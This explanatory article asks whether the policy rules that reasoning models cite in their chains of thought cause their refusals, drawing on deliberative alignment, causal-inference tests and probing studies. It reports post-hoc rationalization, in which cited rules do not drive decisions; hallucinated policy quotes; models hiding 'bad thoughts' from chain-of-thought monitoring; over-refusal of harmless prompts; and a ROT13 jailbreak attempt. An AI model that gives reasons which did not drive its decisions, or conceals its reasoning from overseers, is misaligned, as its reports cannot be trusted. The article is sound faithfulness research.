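# Do the rules a language model cites in its reasoning cause its decisions?

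## Why do language models cite rules in their reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer such models to the public write policies on what the models may help with, and they train the models to refuse requests that break those policies. Since 2024, many models have also written out their reasoning before they answer. When a model refuses a request, this reasoning often names a policy as the reason. The policy may have caused the refusal, or the model may be citing it to justify a refusal that had another cause. The reasoning would look the same in both cases, so reading it cannot show which one happened.

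### How a model writes

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI has released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose internal parameters anyone can download, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts their vocabulary at 201,088 tokens. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If *x* is the user's prompt and *y* is a passage of *n* tokens, the probability that the model writes exactly that passage is

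$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written since. A sentence that cites a rule is therefore part of the input to the answer and can affect it. This dependence alone does not determine how large the effect is.

Between one token and the next, the model passes numbers through a stack of layers. In gpt-oss-20b there are 24 layers, and at every token position the model carries a list of 2,880 numbers from layer to layer, with each layer modifying the list. Such a list is a hidden state. Nobody designed the individual numbers to mean anything in particular, but researchers can record them and look for patterns. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state *h* and returns a probability,

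$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. To build one, a researcher collects hidden states from many conversations, labels each conversation by whether the model went on to refuse, and fits *w* and *b* to the labels. Suppose the probe then predicts refusals in fresh conversations, using hidden states from before the first word of reasoning. In that case information about the coming decision was present at that point. A probe cannot show that the model makes use of the information. For that, researchers have to alter the hidden states and watch what changes.

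A refusal is a reply that declines the request, typically in a one-line apology. An ordinary chat model starts its reply right after the user's prompt. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that such a model has to settle whether to refuse before its first word, since that word is already "Sorry" or "Sure". A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, set off by special markers, and then the answer. It produces both token by token, so the decision could form before the chain of thought begins, during it, or at the switch to the answer.

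Developers get models to reason like this in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at problems in mathematics, coding or science, and training raises the probability of the attempts that earned a reward. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate reasoning written by a larger one.

### What a rule citation looks like

Yamaguchi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks gpt-oss-20b for help with a serious crime. In its chain of thought, the model describes the request as one for instructions that facilitate wrongdoing and writes, "This is definitely disallowed." It then cites a rule, starting with "According to policy", naming a policy called "Illicit behavior" and giving what looks like the policy's wording. The chain of thought ends with "Must refuse", and the user sees only "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

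The model gives its verdict before it cites the rule, which is a little odd for someone applying a rule. The wording is also odd, because the clause the model quotes mentions the manufacture of weapons and the request had nothing to do with weapons. The clause may not exist in that form, since OpenAI warns in the model card that these chains of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect its actual safety policies. But neither oddity proves that the policy played no part. A model could be using what it learned about a policy in training even if it doesn't name the policy until several sentences later.

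OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives a second example, which follows a similar order. A user had encoded a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts every letter by thirteen places, to try to get it past the model's safety training. In its chain of thought, OpenAI's o1 model decodes the message, calls it "disallowed or borderline disallowed" and then writes, "Let's check the policy." After some more reasoning, it refuses.

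In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts asking for the same technical figures about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. One reads like an engineering exercise and the other is blunter. o3 answered the first in full, and the printed portion of its reasoning never mentions a policy. It refused the second, quoting a clause about weapons in its reasoning and concluding, "Under policy we must refuse." OpenAI's policies were the same both times. Yuan and colleagues take the pair as evidence that training a model to refuse on the basis of apparent intent gives brittle results. The pair also shows o3 citing a policy only when it refused, which could be because the citation caused the refusal or because the blunter wording caused both.

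### Deliberative alignment

Earlier safety training gave models little reason to cite rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer. In constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model compares the answers using written principles. OpenAI notes that such methods use the written rules only to produce training labels and don't show their text to the model being trained. That model has to infer from many examples which requests to refuse, and it can learn this without learning the rules that forbid them.

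OpenAI's alternative is deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues presented in December 2024. OpenAI used it for the o-series of reasoning models and later for gpt-oss. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Each training prompt has a safety category, such as erotic content or privacy, and each category has a written specification of what is allowed. OpenAI inserts the relevant specification into the system prompt, the block of instructions before the user's message, and has the model write a chain of thought and an answer. Yuan and colleagues, who reuse this stage, mention that the input also includes an instruction to consult the specification before answering. A model that is given a policy and instructed to use it will write reasoning that refers to the policy.

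A judge, itself a reasoning model with access to the specification, then filters the results. According to Yuan and colleagues, this step removes examples with unsafe answers.

Next, OpenAI deletes the specification from every example that survives and trains the model to produce the chain of thought and the answer from the user's prompt alone. Researchers call this context distillation, in which a model learns to behave without a text as it did when the text was in its input. This explains the "Let's check the policy" in the o1 example. The model that generated the training data had the policy in its input. The trained model learns to write such sentences without the policy, so it has to reconstruct anything it quotes from memory.

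In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model responds to safety prompts, a reward model with access to the specification scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model graded the chain of thought, it could directly reward the model for citing rules well. The paper's introduction, which the Chinese-language post *LLMs之o3* reprints in English, describes this stage as "outcome-based", in contrast to the supervised stage, which trains on the reasoning itself. OpenAI's later documents are more explicit. In the version that Yuan and colleagues developed for GPT-5, the reward models compute their scores from the prompt and the final response. For gpt-oss, OpenAI decided to put no direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought, because its earlier research had found that models under pressure not to have "bad thoughts" could learn to hide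 them and misbehave anyway.

Language models learn to cite rules mainly in the supervised stage of training. Reinforcement learning can still change this habit indirectly, because when an answer scores well, training makes the whole sequence that led to it more likely, including any rules it cites.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safety training), and XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Models that resist jailbreaks better usually refuse more harmless requests too, but o1 achieved a better trade-off than the other models. It also did well on kinds of safety problem that its training had not covered. Guan and colleagues conclude that the approach trains models to be "right for the right reasons". The comparison is better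 evidence that o1's answers are right than that the reasons are, because the benchmarks score only answers and o1 differed from the other models in much more than citing policy.

A model can also cite a rule that is in its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a content-labeling model that receives a developer's policy, writes a chain of thought and then gives a verdict under that policy. Anyone can compare the model's citations with the original text. A model trained with deliberative alignment, however, usually cites from memory, and an outside reader who does not have the policy cannot tell an accurate quotation from an invented one.

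### An open reproduction

OpenAI did not release its training data, but Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built an open counterpart. In *STAR-1*, they describe in detail how they created this data set of reasoning that cites rules.

They gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote one policy for each of eight categories of harm, based on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and a set of rules and responses. GPT-4o sorted the instructions into the categories. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then received each instruction with the matching policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer. The finished training examples leave out the policy, as OpenAI's do.

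GPT-4o also served as the judge, and here it did read the reasoning. It scored each example on safety, policy relevancy (whether the reasoning applied only the relevant rules from the assigned policy) and reasoning accuracy (whether the reasoning was logical, coherent and consistent with the final answer). Wang and colleagues kept only the 2,368 examples that scored 10 on all three, then selected 1,000 of those for variety.

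The team fine-tuned five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and a thousand examples were enough to change their behavior a great deal. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards and raised its average rate of safe responses on four benchmarks from 55.7 to 94.6 percent. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 35.8 to 90.3 percent. Across all five models, reasoning ability on other tasks fell by only 1.1 percent on average.

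Citing a fitting rule is a format that a model can learn from a small set of examples, much as it might learn the layout of a business letter. The filter is designed to select for this format, since it discards examples that cite an irrelevant rule. Even for the reasoning accuracy score, the strictest of the three on this point, the judge only checks whether the text of the reasoning agrees with the answer. It cannot check whether DeepSeek-R1 would have answered differently under a different rule.

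Wang and colleagues attribute much of their success to the policy-based reasoning in the training data, which suggests that the citations have some effect during training. But a model might learn to make better decisions from this reasoning and later make them without relying on the particular clause it cites.

### What the training rewards

The supervised stage has a simple objective. Write *x* for the user's prompt, *z* for the chain of thought and *y* for the answer. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity small, averaged over the examples:

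$$-\log p(z, y \mid x) = -\log p(z \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, z).$$

The first term on the right shrinks as the model gets better at reproducing the reasoning, including its citations, and the second shrinks as it gets better at giving the right answer after that reasoning. Every token has equal weight. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes this as a limitation of current methods, which give the rules and the analysis that follows them the same importance.

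Suppose two models train on the same examples. One learns to recall a rule, apply it to the request and answer accordingly. The other learns to recognize requests that call for a refusal and, separately, which clause usually accompanies them. If the request alone predicts the right answer in every training example, the two models can do equally well on both terms. Every instruction in STAR-1 came from a collection of harmful ones, so a model had little chance to learn that a different rule would call for a different answer.

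Other training methods use different selection criteria but leave the same gap. *STAR-S* (2026) has a model generate reasoning about safety rules and filters the samples by outcome, keeping those in which the model refused a harmful request or complied with a harmless one. *RePolicy* (2026) trains a guard model, which reviews the actions of other AI systems, to choose the applicable policy from a set that includes decoys and then judge whether the actions were safe. Its reinforcement learning stage rewards and improves both the choice and the judgment, but it doesn't reward the model for basing its judgment on the policy it chose.

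The GPT-5 version of reinforcement learning makes the point with simple arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues score each response for helpfulness, *h*, and safety, *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A polite refusal with *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1 earns 0.5 whether the chain of thought carefully applied the right clause, named the wrong one, or named none.

Training can still make a model's decisions depend on the rules it cites, even when the training doesn't require this. Recalling a rule and working through it may be the easiest way for a model to get hard cases right, and reinforcement learning on outcomes would then strengthen the habit because it leads to higher reward. Guan and colleagues offer some support for this, reporting that outcome-based reinforcement learning refined the safety reasoning the model had learned in the supervised stage. But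 Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that smaller models could pick up the reasoning patterns of larger ones and still give unsafe answers. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a model's decision to refuse varied much less once they held its chain of thought fixed, though a chain of thought contains a good deal besides the rule it cites.

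## What would it take for a cited rule to cause a decision?

A policy clause can fit a request exactly without being the reason a model refused it. The philosopher Donald Davidson drew the same distinction for people in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). For Davidson, a reason is an attitude in favor of some kind of action, together with a belief that a particular action is of that kind. Someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it." For example, a guest might have a good reason to leave a party, because the babysitter has to get home, but leave out of boredom. Davidson argued that the difference is causal, because the reason someone acted on is a cause of the action.

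Other philosophers of the time thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a pattern of rules and practices. For example, we understand why a driver near a turn raises an arm once we see the movement as signaling. Davidson accepted that reasons do this, but thought an explanation must also show that the person acted because of the reason. Knowing the signaling rule gives the driver a reason to raise an arm, but doesn't show that the driver raised it for that reason. Similarly, a rule citation in a chain of thought doesn't show that the rule caused the model's decision. We can apply this distinction without deciding whether models have beliefs or attitudes, by asking what made a difference to the output.

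### The rule and the sentence that cites it

"Clause 4 caused the refusal" can mean that the refusal depended on the rule, or that it depended on the sentence in the chain of thought that cites the rule. These are separate claims, because a rule can affect the decision without being cited. If the policy is in the prompt, every later token depends on it directly, including the first word of the answer. If the model learned the policy in training, the policy's effects are in the model's weights, which it uses at every step. Either way, the model could refuse because of the rule and also write a citation that has no effect on the decision.

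Conversely, a decision could depend on the sentence citing a rule even if the rule doesn't exist. If a model invents a clause, as gpt-oss can, quoting it could still make the model more likely to refuse.

In an experiment reported in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a cue in the prompt suggested an answer, and the model switched to it in more than half of 100 examples. Only 15 percent of responses written with the cue contained a step that mattered to the answer, compared with 58 percent of responses written without it. The cue was a suggested answer, not a rule, but a policy in the prompt could work in the same way. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) found something similar inside models. Its test overwrites hidden states at the positions of the chain of thought and compares the damage with that from overwriting matched control positions. In some cases there was almost no difference,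 although the written reasoning looked plausible.

Mediation analysis, a standard method in statistics, splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that goes around it. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applies it to chains of thought. The method pairs each question with an altered version (one example replaces Vulcan with Neptune), collects the model's reasoning for both, and then combines questions and reasoning in different ways. The same arithmetic works for rules. Let *r* be a policy that forbids a request and *r′* a version that allows it, let $z_r$ and $z_{r'}$ be the chains of thought the model writes under each, and let *p*(*r*, *z*) be the probability of refusal given a policy and a chain of thought. Then

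$$p(r, z_r) - p(r', z_{r'}) = \underbrace{[p(r, z_r) - p(r', z_r)]}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{[p(r', z_r) - p(r', z_{r'})]}_{\text{indirect effect}}.$$

Changing the policy while keeping the reasoning text gives the direct effect, and changing the text while keeping the policy gives the indirect effect. In a made-up example, a model refuses with probability 0.95 under the original policy and 0.15 under the altered one, so the rule's total effect is 0.80. If the model refuses with probability 0.85 when the prompt contains the altered policy but the old reasoning stays, the direct effect is 0.10 and the indirect effect through the text is 0.70. If another model refuses with probability 0.20 in that same condition, the direct effect is 0.75 and the indirect effect is 0.05. The rule affects the decision equally in both models, but a reader would learn much about the decision from the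 reasoning only in the first. Even there, the 0.70 is the effect of the whole chain of thought, and the sentence citing the rule may account for little of it.

### Four causal structures

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four possible causal structures linking an instruction, a chain of thought and an answer. In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the reasoning, and the reasoning alone determines the answer. In a common-cause structure, the instruction shapes both the reasoning and the answer, but the reasoning has no effect on the answer. Bao and colleagues call this "explaining" as opposed to reasoning, since the model writes text to suit an answer it is already likely to give. In the third structure, the instruction affects the reasoning and both affect the answer. In the fourth, neither affects the answer.

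To find out which diagram fits, the team changed one part and kept the others fixed. On long addition problems, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell only from 78.2 to 76.4 percent when they put random digits into its reasoning. It fell to 22.8 percent when they left the reasoning alone and added a line to the instruction favoring a wrong answer. These results match the common-cause pattern. In multiplication, random digits took accuracy from 45.4 percent to zero, so the answer did depend on the written steps. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, later added a fourth part for the separate thinking that reasoning models do before they write out their steps. They note that a real model is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

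These diagrams are too coarse for rule citations, because the instruction includes both the policy and the user's request. If the common cause of a citation and a refusal is the policy, then the rule governs the decision. If it is the request's alarming wording, the rule may have done nothing. The causal chain that Bao and colleagues treat as ideal is also stricter than necessary, since a policy can govern a decision without going through the written reasoning. Four cases cover the possibilities better:

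- *The citation decides.* The rule leads the model to write the citation, and the citation leads it to refuse.
- *The rule decides.* The rule leads the model to refuse and, by a separate route, to write the citation.
- *Post-hoc rationalization.* Something else, such as alarming wording, leads the model to refuse, and the model adds a citation that suits the refusal.
- *Overdetermination.* The rule and something else both push the model to refuse, and either would have been enough.

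An experimenter has three obvious ways to intervene. They can remove the rule, delete the sentence that cites it, or resample from just before that sentence, having the model write the rest again many times.

| Case | Remove the rule | Delete the citation | Resample from before the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The citation decides | Refusals drop | Refusals drop | The model refuses mainly in runs that cite the rule |
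| The rule decides | Refusals drop | Refusals continue | The model refuses with or without a citation |
| Post-hoc rationalization | Refusals continue | Refusals continue | The model refuses, perhaps citing a different clause |
| Overdetermination | Refusals continue | Refusals continue | The model refuses with or without a citation |

None of the three interventions reliably distinguishes post-hoc rationalization from overdetermination. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to remove the other cause of the refusal while leaving the rule in place, for instance by rewriting an alarming request in bland terms without changing its substance. The model should then comply if the citation was a rationalization, but still refuse if the refusal was overdetermined, because the rule is sufficient on its own.

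Resampling reveals nothing about the citation's effect if every new run cites the same clause, and deleting the sentence may achieve little if the model writes it again two lines later. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests the link from text to answer more strictly. Its procedure changes one written step, cuts off everything after it and forces the model to continue from there. The model could still restore the removed content as it continues, so the experimenter has to check the new text for fresh citations.

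Comparing replies that cite a rule with replies that don't would be much easier than these interventions, but it can't replace them. If the rule produces both the citation and the refusal, the two will appear together even if the citation has no effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that the philosopher David Lewis excluded a kind of reasoning he called backtracking from tests of causation. An example of backtracking is to argue that without the citation the rule would not have applied, and so the model would have complied. The right comparison keeps everything before the change the same. Resampling does this because it keeps the prompt and the earlier reasoning, but comparing the two o3 replies about a pyrotechnic charge does not, because their prompts differed.

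Chance also complicates the comparison. A model might refuse a prompt once and comply the next time with nothing changed. In Lewis's version of the theory for such cases, one event depends on another if the first would have been much less likely without the second. An experimenter can estimate the chance of refusal with and without the rule by running the same prompt repeatedly in each condition.

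### The removal test

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turn this comparison into a formal test of whether models credit a piece of information when, and only when, their answer depends on it. The information they study includes users' suggestions, search results and notes in the system prompt, but the definitions also apply to a policy clause.

Let *s* be a piece of information that points to a particular answer $a_s$. For a clause that forbids a request, $a_s$ is a refusal. The experimenter first records the model's answer *a* with everything in the prompt. They then remove *s*, change nothing else, sample *N* new answers and count how many match $a_s$. Call this count *c*. With two thresholds *L* and *U*, where *L* is smaller than *U*, the influence of *s* is

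$$\text{INFL}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ matches } a_s \text{ and } c \le L, \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ does not match } a_s \text{ or } c \ge U, \\ \text{unscored} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhou and colleagues set *N* = 4, *L* = 1 and *U* = 3. A clause is therefore influential if the model refuses with the clause in place and refuses at most once in four tries without it. If the model still refuses three or four times, the clause is non-influential. If it refuses twice, the clause is unscored, which happened for 1 to 6 percent of the user suggestions in their tests. When they simulated drawing the four answers again, 97 to 98 percent of the labels stayed the same.

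Next, let ATTR(*s*) be 1 if the model credits its answer to *s* and 0 if it doesn't. Zhou and colleagues read this from a line at the end of the answer, where the model lists what it relied on. In a chain of thought, a rule citation would play that role. An omission is an influential piece that the model does not credit (INFL = 1, ATTR = 0). A false attribution is a non-influential piece that the model does credit (INFL = 0, ATTR = 1). The omission rate is the share of influential pieces that the model leaves out, and the false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential pieces that it credits. Balanced accuracy combines them:

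$$\text{BA} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{omission rate} + \text{false-attribution rate}).$$

A model that always credits the information scores 0.5, as does one that never does.

Suppose a model has a policy in its prompt, refuses 100 requests and cites clause 4 each time. The experimenter deletes clause 4 and reruns each request once (*N* = 1, *L* = 0, *U* = 1), and the model still refuses 90 of them. Clause 4 was therefore influential for 10 requests and non-influential for 90. Since the model cited it every time, it made 90 false attributions and no omissions. Its false-attribution rate is 90 out of 90, or 100 percent, and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. The 10 correct citations don't show that the model can tell when clause 4 is influential, because it also cited the clause when it wasn't.

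A single rerun can also hide what kind of model this is. Perhaps there are 90 requests that the model always refuses without clause 4 and 10 that it never does. Four reruns per request would then give the same result as one: 90 false attributions and 10 correct ones. But perhaps the model refuses every one of the 100 requests with probability 0.9 once the clause is gone. The chance of three or four refusals in four tries is then

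$$4(0.9)^3(0.1) + (0.9)^4 \approx 0.948.$$

On average, about 95 requests would count as false attributions, about 5 would go unscored, and fewer than one would count as influential. The clause does raise the chance of refusal from 0.9 to 1 on every request in this second model, but that effect is too small for the thresholds to detect.

### When either cause would have been enough

The removal test gives the same score to a clause that did nothing and a clause that caused the decision but had a backup. Lewis recognized this problem for causation in general. An event is a cause if the effect depends on it, but it can also be a cause when the effect doesn't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds back after seeing the first fire and kill him. The first assassin caused the death, although the dictator would have died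 without that shot. Policies can easily produce this situation, which is called preemption. A model might refuse a request because of clause 4, yet refuse under a general clause about harm if clause 4 weren't there. The removal test would count its citation of clause 4 as a false attribution, even though clause 4 produced the refusal.

Strict overdetermination, in which both assassins fire and both bullets arrive together, is harder to judge. Lewis thought that people have no clear intuitions about such cases and that the cases make poor tests of a theory. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many other authors take them to show that an effect need not depend on its cause. If they are right, the removal test misses real causes whenever a rule and an alarming phrase would each have been enough for a refusal.

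One remedy is to change the rule instead of removing it. In another of Lewis's examples, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers advance because of the major, who has the higher rank, but they would also have advanced on the sergeant's order alone. Silencing the major would therefore not change what they do, but changing the major's order would, because they would follow the new order and ignore the sergeant. An experimenter can run a similar swap test on a model by replacing a clause that forbids something with one that allows it. The test detects the rule's effect if the rule takes priority over the other cause. It may miss that effect if alarming wording is enough to produce a refusal whatever the policy allows.

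Another remedy is to add the cause and see whether the effect follows. Andreas and Günther (2022) base their definition of causation on this kind of test. They start from a model that leaves open which events occur, introduce the candidate cause and check whether it brings about the effect. The test doesn't require imagining that the cause is absent, so it can still identify the cause when a second sufficient cause is present.

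In the clause 4 example, suppose the experimenter rewrites the 90 requests in bland terms and restores the clause. The model now refuses 40 of them, and it refuses none when the clause is removed again. For these 40 requests, the clause is enough without the alarming wording, and the first experiment showed that the alarming wording is enough without the clause. So the removal test found 10 refusals in which clause 4 mattered and missed up to 40 more. The number missed could be lower than 40 because the rewritten requests show only what the clause can do when the wording is bland. With the original wording, the model might have settled on refusing before the clause had any effect. In the other 50 refusals, citing the clause looks like post-hoc rationalization, since the model refused without the clause and the clause wasn't enough to make it refuse the bland versions.

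Zhou and colleagues state that their test measures dependence, not what a model relied on internally. They describe a response in which the two seem to differ. In its reasoning, the model failed to recognize the phrase "Quality Vandal" and used a search result, but it gave the same answer in three of four reruns without that result. The test therefore scored the model's crediting of the search result as a false attribution, although the model seems to have relied on the result in that run.

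Several clauses can also forbid the same request. If three do, deleting any one of them may change nothing, so each counts as non-influential even if deleting all three would end the refusals. Zhou and colleagues point out that information with joint effects has to be tested in combinations, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Keeping or deleting each clause in a ten-clause policy gives 1,024 versions, so taking four samples of each requires 4,096 runs for one request.

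### Rules in the weights

All of these tests require the rule to be text that an experimenter can delete or rewrite. gpt-oss-safeguard has its rules in the prompt, but a model trained with deliberative alignment usually has no rule there to delete.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model's decision *Y* as

$$Y = f_\theta(X, U_Y),$$

where *X* is the prompt, θ stands for the model's parameters and $U_Y$ for influences that an outsider does not see, such as the model's general tendencies and the randomness in sampling. An experimenter can get around this ignorance by changing a single thing in *X*. In the paper's example, a model judges a story in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. Someone then inserts the word "secretly". If the judgment changes, the word made the difference, whatever else was going on in the model.

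A learned rule is somewhere among the billions of numbers in θ, and nobody knows which ones encode clause 4. Adding "ignore clause 4" to the prompt changes *X*, and it tests whether the model obeys the new instruction. Retraining the model without clause 4 comes closer to removing the rule, but it is expensive and may change the model in other ways. Zhou and colleagues note that even a system prompt is hard to remove without changing the task.

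It is also less clear what it means for a rule in the weights to cause a decision. OpenAI's written policies shaped the training examples, the examples shaped the parameters, and the parameters produce the refusals. Lewis counted an event at the start of such a chain as a cause of whatever comes at the end, though other philosophers dispute that causation always carries through such chains. But on Lewis's view, the policies would be a cause even if the model had learned only to refuse when it sees certain alarming words. A governing rule must meet a stricter condition, which is that a relevant change to the rule would change the decision. For a rule in the weights, the relevant change is to what the model learned, because editing OpenAI's policy document doesn't affect a model that has finished training.

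When experimenters can't change the rule, they can change the facts it applies to. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) proposes such a test, called self-faithfulness, for systems that match patients to clinical trials. If a system rejects a patient because the trial accepts only stage IV cancer, then changing the patient's record to stage IV should reverse the decision. More generally, a decision that rests on a stated condition should flip when that condition no longer holds. Suppose a model refuses a request and cites a clause that forbids instructions for making weapons but allows questions about their history. If the experimenter changes the request to a historical question and the model still refuses on the same ground, it isn't applying the clause it cites.

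If the model now answers, the result is harder to interpret, because the model could be applying the clause or following a pattern learned from its training examples, in which questions about history usually get an answer. To tell which, an experimenter needs requests for which the clause and the pattern would lead to different responses, such as a question that sounds historical but asks for working instructions.

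## Is the decision fixed before the reasoning is written?

If a model is certain to refuse before it writes any reasoning, then quoting a rule in that reasoning can't have caused the refusal, although the rule itself may have. In 2026 several research teams looked for such early decisions by reading hidden states before the reasoning began, cutting the reasoning short, or pushing the hidden states toward the opposite decision. They found that outcomes are often predictable very early. This may not mean that the decision is already fixed, because an outcome can be predictable well before the step that causes it.

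### Predicting a refusal from the first token

In June 2026, researchers tested refusals in four open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. They used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. The harmful set combined 2,000 jailbreak-style requests from a collection called WildJailbreak with 500 expert-written prompts from FORTRESS, which covers risks to national security and public safety. Many of the harmless prompts sounded dangerous enough for a model to refuse them by mistake.

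The models differed widely on these prompts. gpt-oss-20b complied with 26.5 percent of the harmful set and refused 44.9 percent of the harmless set. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9 percent of the harmful set and refused 6.0 percent of the harmless set.

The researchers recorded the hidden state at the first token of each chain of thought and trained probes to predict from it whether the model would refuse or comply. The probes had AUROC scores between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refusal than to a randomly chosen case of compliance. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. When the researchers turned the refusal scores into yes-or-no predictions, balanced accuracy was about 88 percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of refusals predicted correctly and the percentage of cases of compliance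 predicted correctly.

A control classifier given only the text of the first token, without the hidden state, predicted the outcome little better than chance. The hidden state at that token also reflects the whole prompt, and the signal was already rising at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

Refusals and compliances were easy to separate at the start of the reasoning, much harder through the middle, and easy again at the end. The researchers saw the same dip in five other models, including the larger Qwen3-32B and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The dip might reflect real indecision. It could also arise because hidden states in the middle of the reasoning mostly carry information about the sentence in progress, which would make the coming decision harder for a simple probe to find.

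### How much easy prompts help the probe

A probe can score well without detecting a decision. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes probes that separated harmful prompts from ordinary benign ones at many stages of a model's training. They scored about 0.9 or higher even near initialization, when the model had learned almost nothing. According to the post, a few telltale words were probably enough to tell the two groups apart. If a model refuses nearly everything that contains such words, a probe that detects the words will also predict its refusals.

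The prompts in the June experiment make this harder, since many of the harmless ones sound dangerous and many of the harmful ones are disguised. The refusal rates allow a rough check. gpt-oss-20b refused about 1,838 of the 2,500 harmful prompts and 1,295 of the 2,885 harmless ones. A classifier that identified harmful prompts perfectly and predicted refusal for those alone would catch 59 percent of the refusals and 71 percent of the compliances, for a balanced accuracy of 65 percent. The same calculation gives between 55 and 60 percent for the other three models. Within either prompt set alone, telling harmful from harmless wouldn't help. The probes at 88 percent were therefore picking up something closer to what each model would do.

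A model's hidden states at the end of the prompt can't contain a fixed decision in every case. Given the same prompt, the model computes the same states at the last token every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, yet random sampling can lead it to refuse in one run and comply in the next. Those states can therefore encode the probability of a refusal but not the outcome of a particular run. If a model refuses a prompt 60 percent of the time, even the best possible prediction from them will be wrong in 40 percent of runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that holding one chain of thought fixed removed much of the variation in refusals, so some of what decides a run must come after the prompt.

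### When the outcome stops changing

To see how much room was left for the reasoning, the June researchers held fixed a prompt and the first part of a chain of thought, and had the model write the rest many times. If a share *q* of these continuations ends in refusal, the continuation variance is

$$4q(1-q).$$

The factor of 4 makes the variance range from 0, when every continuation ends the same way, to 1, when they split evenly. If 19 of 20 continuations end in refusal, *q* is 0.95 and the variance is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19. The researchers found very low variance, and the outcome rarely changed after roughly the first 20 percent of the reasoning.

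A low average variance can hide a minority of prompts on which the reasoning matters a great deal. Suppose a model always refuses or always complies on 90 out of 100 prompts, and is evenly split on the other ten. The average variance is then 0.10, but on those ten prompts the decision is not fixed before the model starts writing. They would tend to be borderline requests, where consulting a policy would be most useful.

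In many chains of thought, the model seems to change its decision. It may start to plan an answer, raise a safety concern and then turn back toward answering. The researchers had three other language models label each sentence as leaning toward compliance, leaning toward refusal or neutral, and took the majority label. Wherever the text switched sides, they sampled 100 continuations from before the switch and 100 from after it. They counted the outcome as settled if at least 95 percent of the continuations from before the switch ended the same way.

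Only 15 to 34 percent of the chains of thought contained a switch, depending on the model. About 74 percent of the switches happened when the outcome was already settled, and between 71 and 92 percent of them made no statistically significant difference to it. These figures pool the harmful and harmless prompts, but the pattern was the same in each set.

The remaining switches had a measurable effect, and 87 to 98 percent of them moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. Switches were rarer in gpt-oss-20b than in the other models, at about 32 per 100 chains of thought, but around nine of those 32 had a measurable effect. The test could miss smaller effects. With 100 continuations on each side, a shift from 50 to 60 percent refusals would usually not reach statistical significance.

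For rule citations, the larger limitation is that the labels record only which decision a sentence favors. If a model declares a request disallowed and then quotes a clause, as gpt-oss-20b did in the example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, it never switches sides, so the quotation would not be tested. Rule citations may have been among both the switches that mattered and those that didn't.

Another of the June experiments suggests that the reasoning does affect some decisions. The researchers cut off chains of thought at different points and forced the model to answer. In most of the models, longer reasoning led to more compliance with both harmful and harmless prompts, while in gpt-oss-20b it led to less compliance with both. Longer reasoning changed the models' decisions but did not reliably make them better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

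### Pushing a model toward the other decision

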